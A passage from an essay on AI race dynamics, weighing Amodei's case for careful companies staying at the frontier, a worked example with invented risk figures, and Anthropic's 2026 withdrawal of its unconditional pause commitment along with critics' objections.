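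Amodei argues that nobody can realistically stop AI or slow it very much. The basic method for building powerful systems is so simple that if one company doesn't build them, others will do so almost as quickly. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian governments would continue. He therefore wants democracies to restrict those governments' access to advanced chips. The resulting lead would give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

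On this view, a careful company can do more good by staying at the front of the race than by dropping out. It can study the most capable systems, advise governments from experience and show competitors that safety measures are affordable. As some evidence for the last point, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023.

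The main reply is that each company in the race is part of the threat the others cite. The atomic scientists were racing against a German project that barely existed, whereas AI companies have real rivals, which are hurrying partly because of them. Hassabis, who runs one of these companies, told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*).

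Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company's AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's would carry 30%. If the careful company holds back, the rival has a 90% chance of finishing first, and the overall risk is 28%. If it races, each has a 50% chance of finishing first, and the overall risk would fall to 20% if the race had no other effect.

But both companies would have less time for safety work. If the lost time raised each company's risk by five percentage points, the total would be 25%, and racing would still be the better choice. If it raised each company's risk by ten points, the total would be 30%, and the careful company would have made the world more dangerous by joining the race.

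The rival may also believe that it is the careful one and reach the same conclusion. If both companies agreed to take longer, and the extra time cut their risks to 5% and 15%, the total risk would fall to 10%. An agreement could be much better than racing or dropping out alone. Amodei's strongest answer is that no such agreement exists and that authoritarian governments might not keep one. That is a reason to doubt that a lone pause would work, but it does not show that racing is safe.

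### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unconditional commitment to stop unilaterally with a new version of its safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The original policy required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safeguards, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

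The company argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, in an interview quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made little sense to make such promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

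Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the danger was low, but those tests did not prove that the danger was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Some of the strongest security measures might be impossible without government help, and the US government was prioritizing competitiveness. The company said it would rather admit these problems than weaken the definitions of its future safety levels to make them easy to meet. It promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

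Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now see companies' safety commitments as worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Anthropic's own evidence supports this criticism, because if competitors copied its first policy, they may also copy its decision to drop the promise.

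The February policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. These conditions improve on the Manhattan Project, which had no stated rule for stopping.

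But they leave out the case that worries people most. Two equally advanced companies might both follow this policy, with neither able to show that its AI is safe. Neither has a clear lead, and neither faces only safe competitors, so neither has promised to wait, and each can truthfully give the other as its reason for continuing.

Anthropic's defence depends on what its competitors would do if it stopped. If they would carry on at the same speed, Anthropic would lose influence by pausing and the world would gain little time. But a pause could slow them too if they are hurrying mainly to keep up with Anthropic. Outsiders have little evidence either way, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the view that its competitors would carry on.

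The company also judges for itself whether it has a clear lead and whether its competitors are safe. Outside reviewers can criticise its reports but cannot order it to delay. Goudsmit had good evidence but no power to stop the bomb, whereas the officials who paused virus research could withhold funding.
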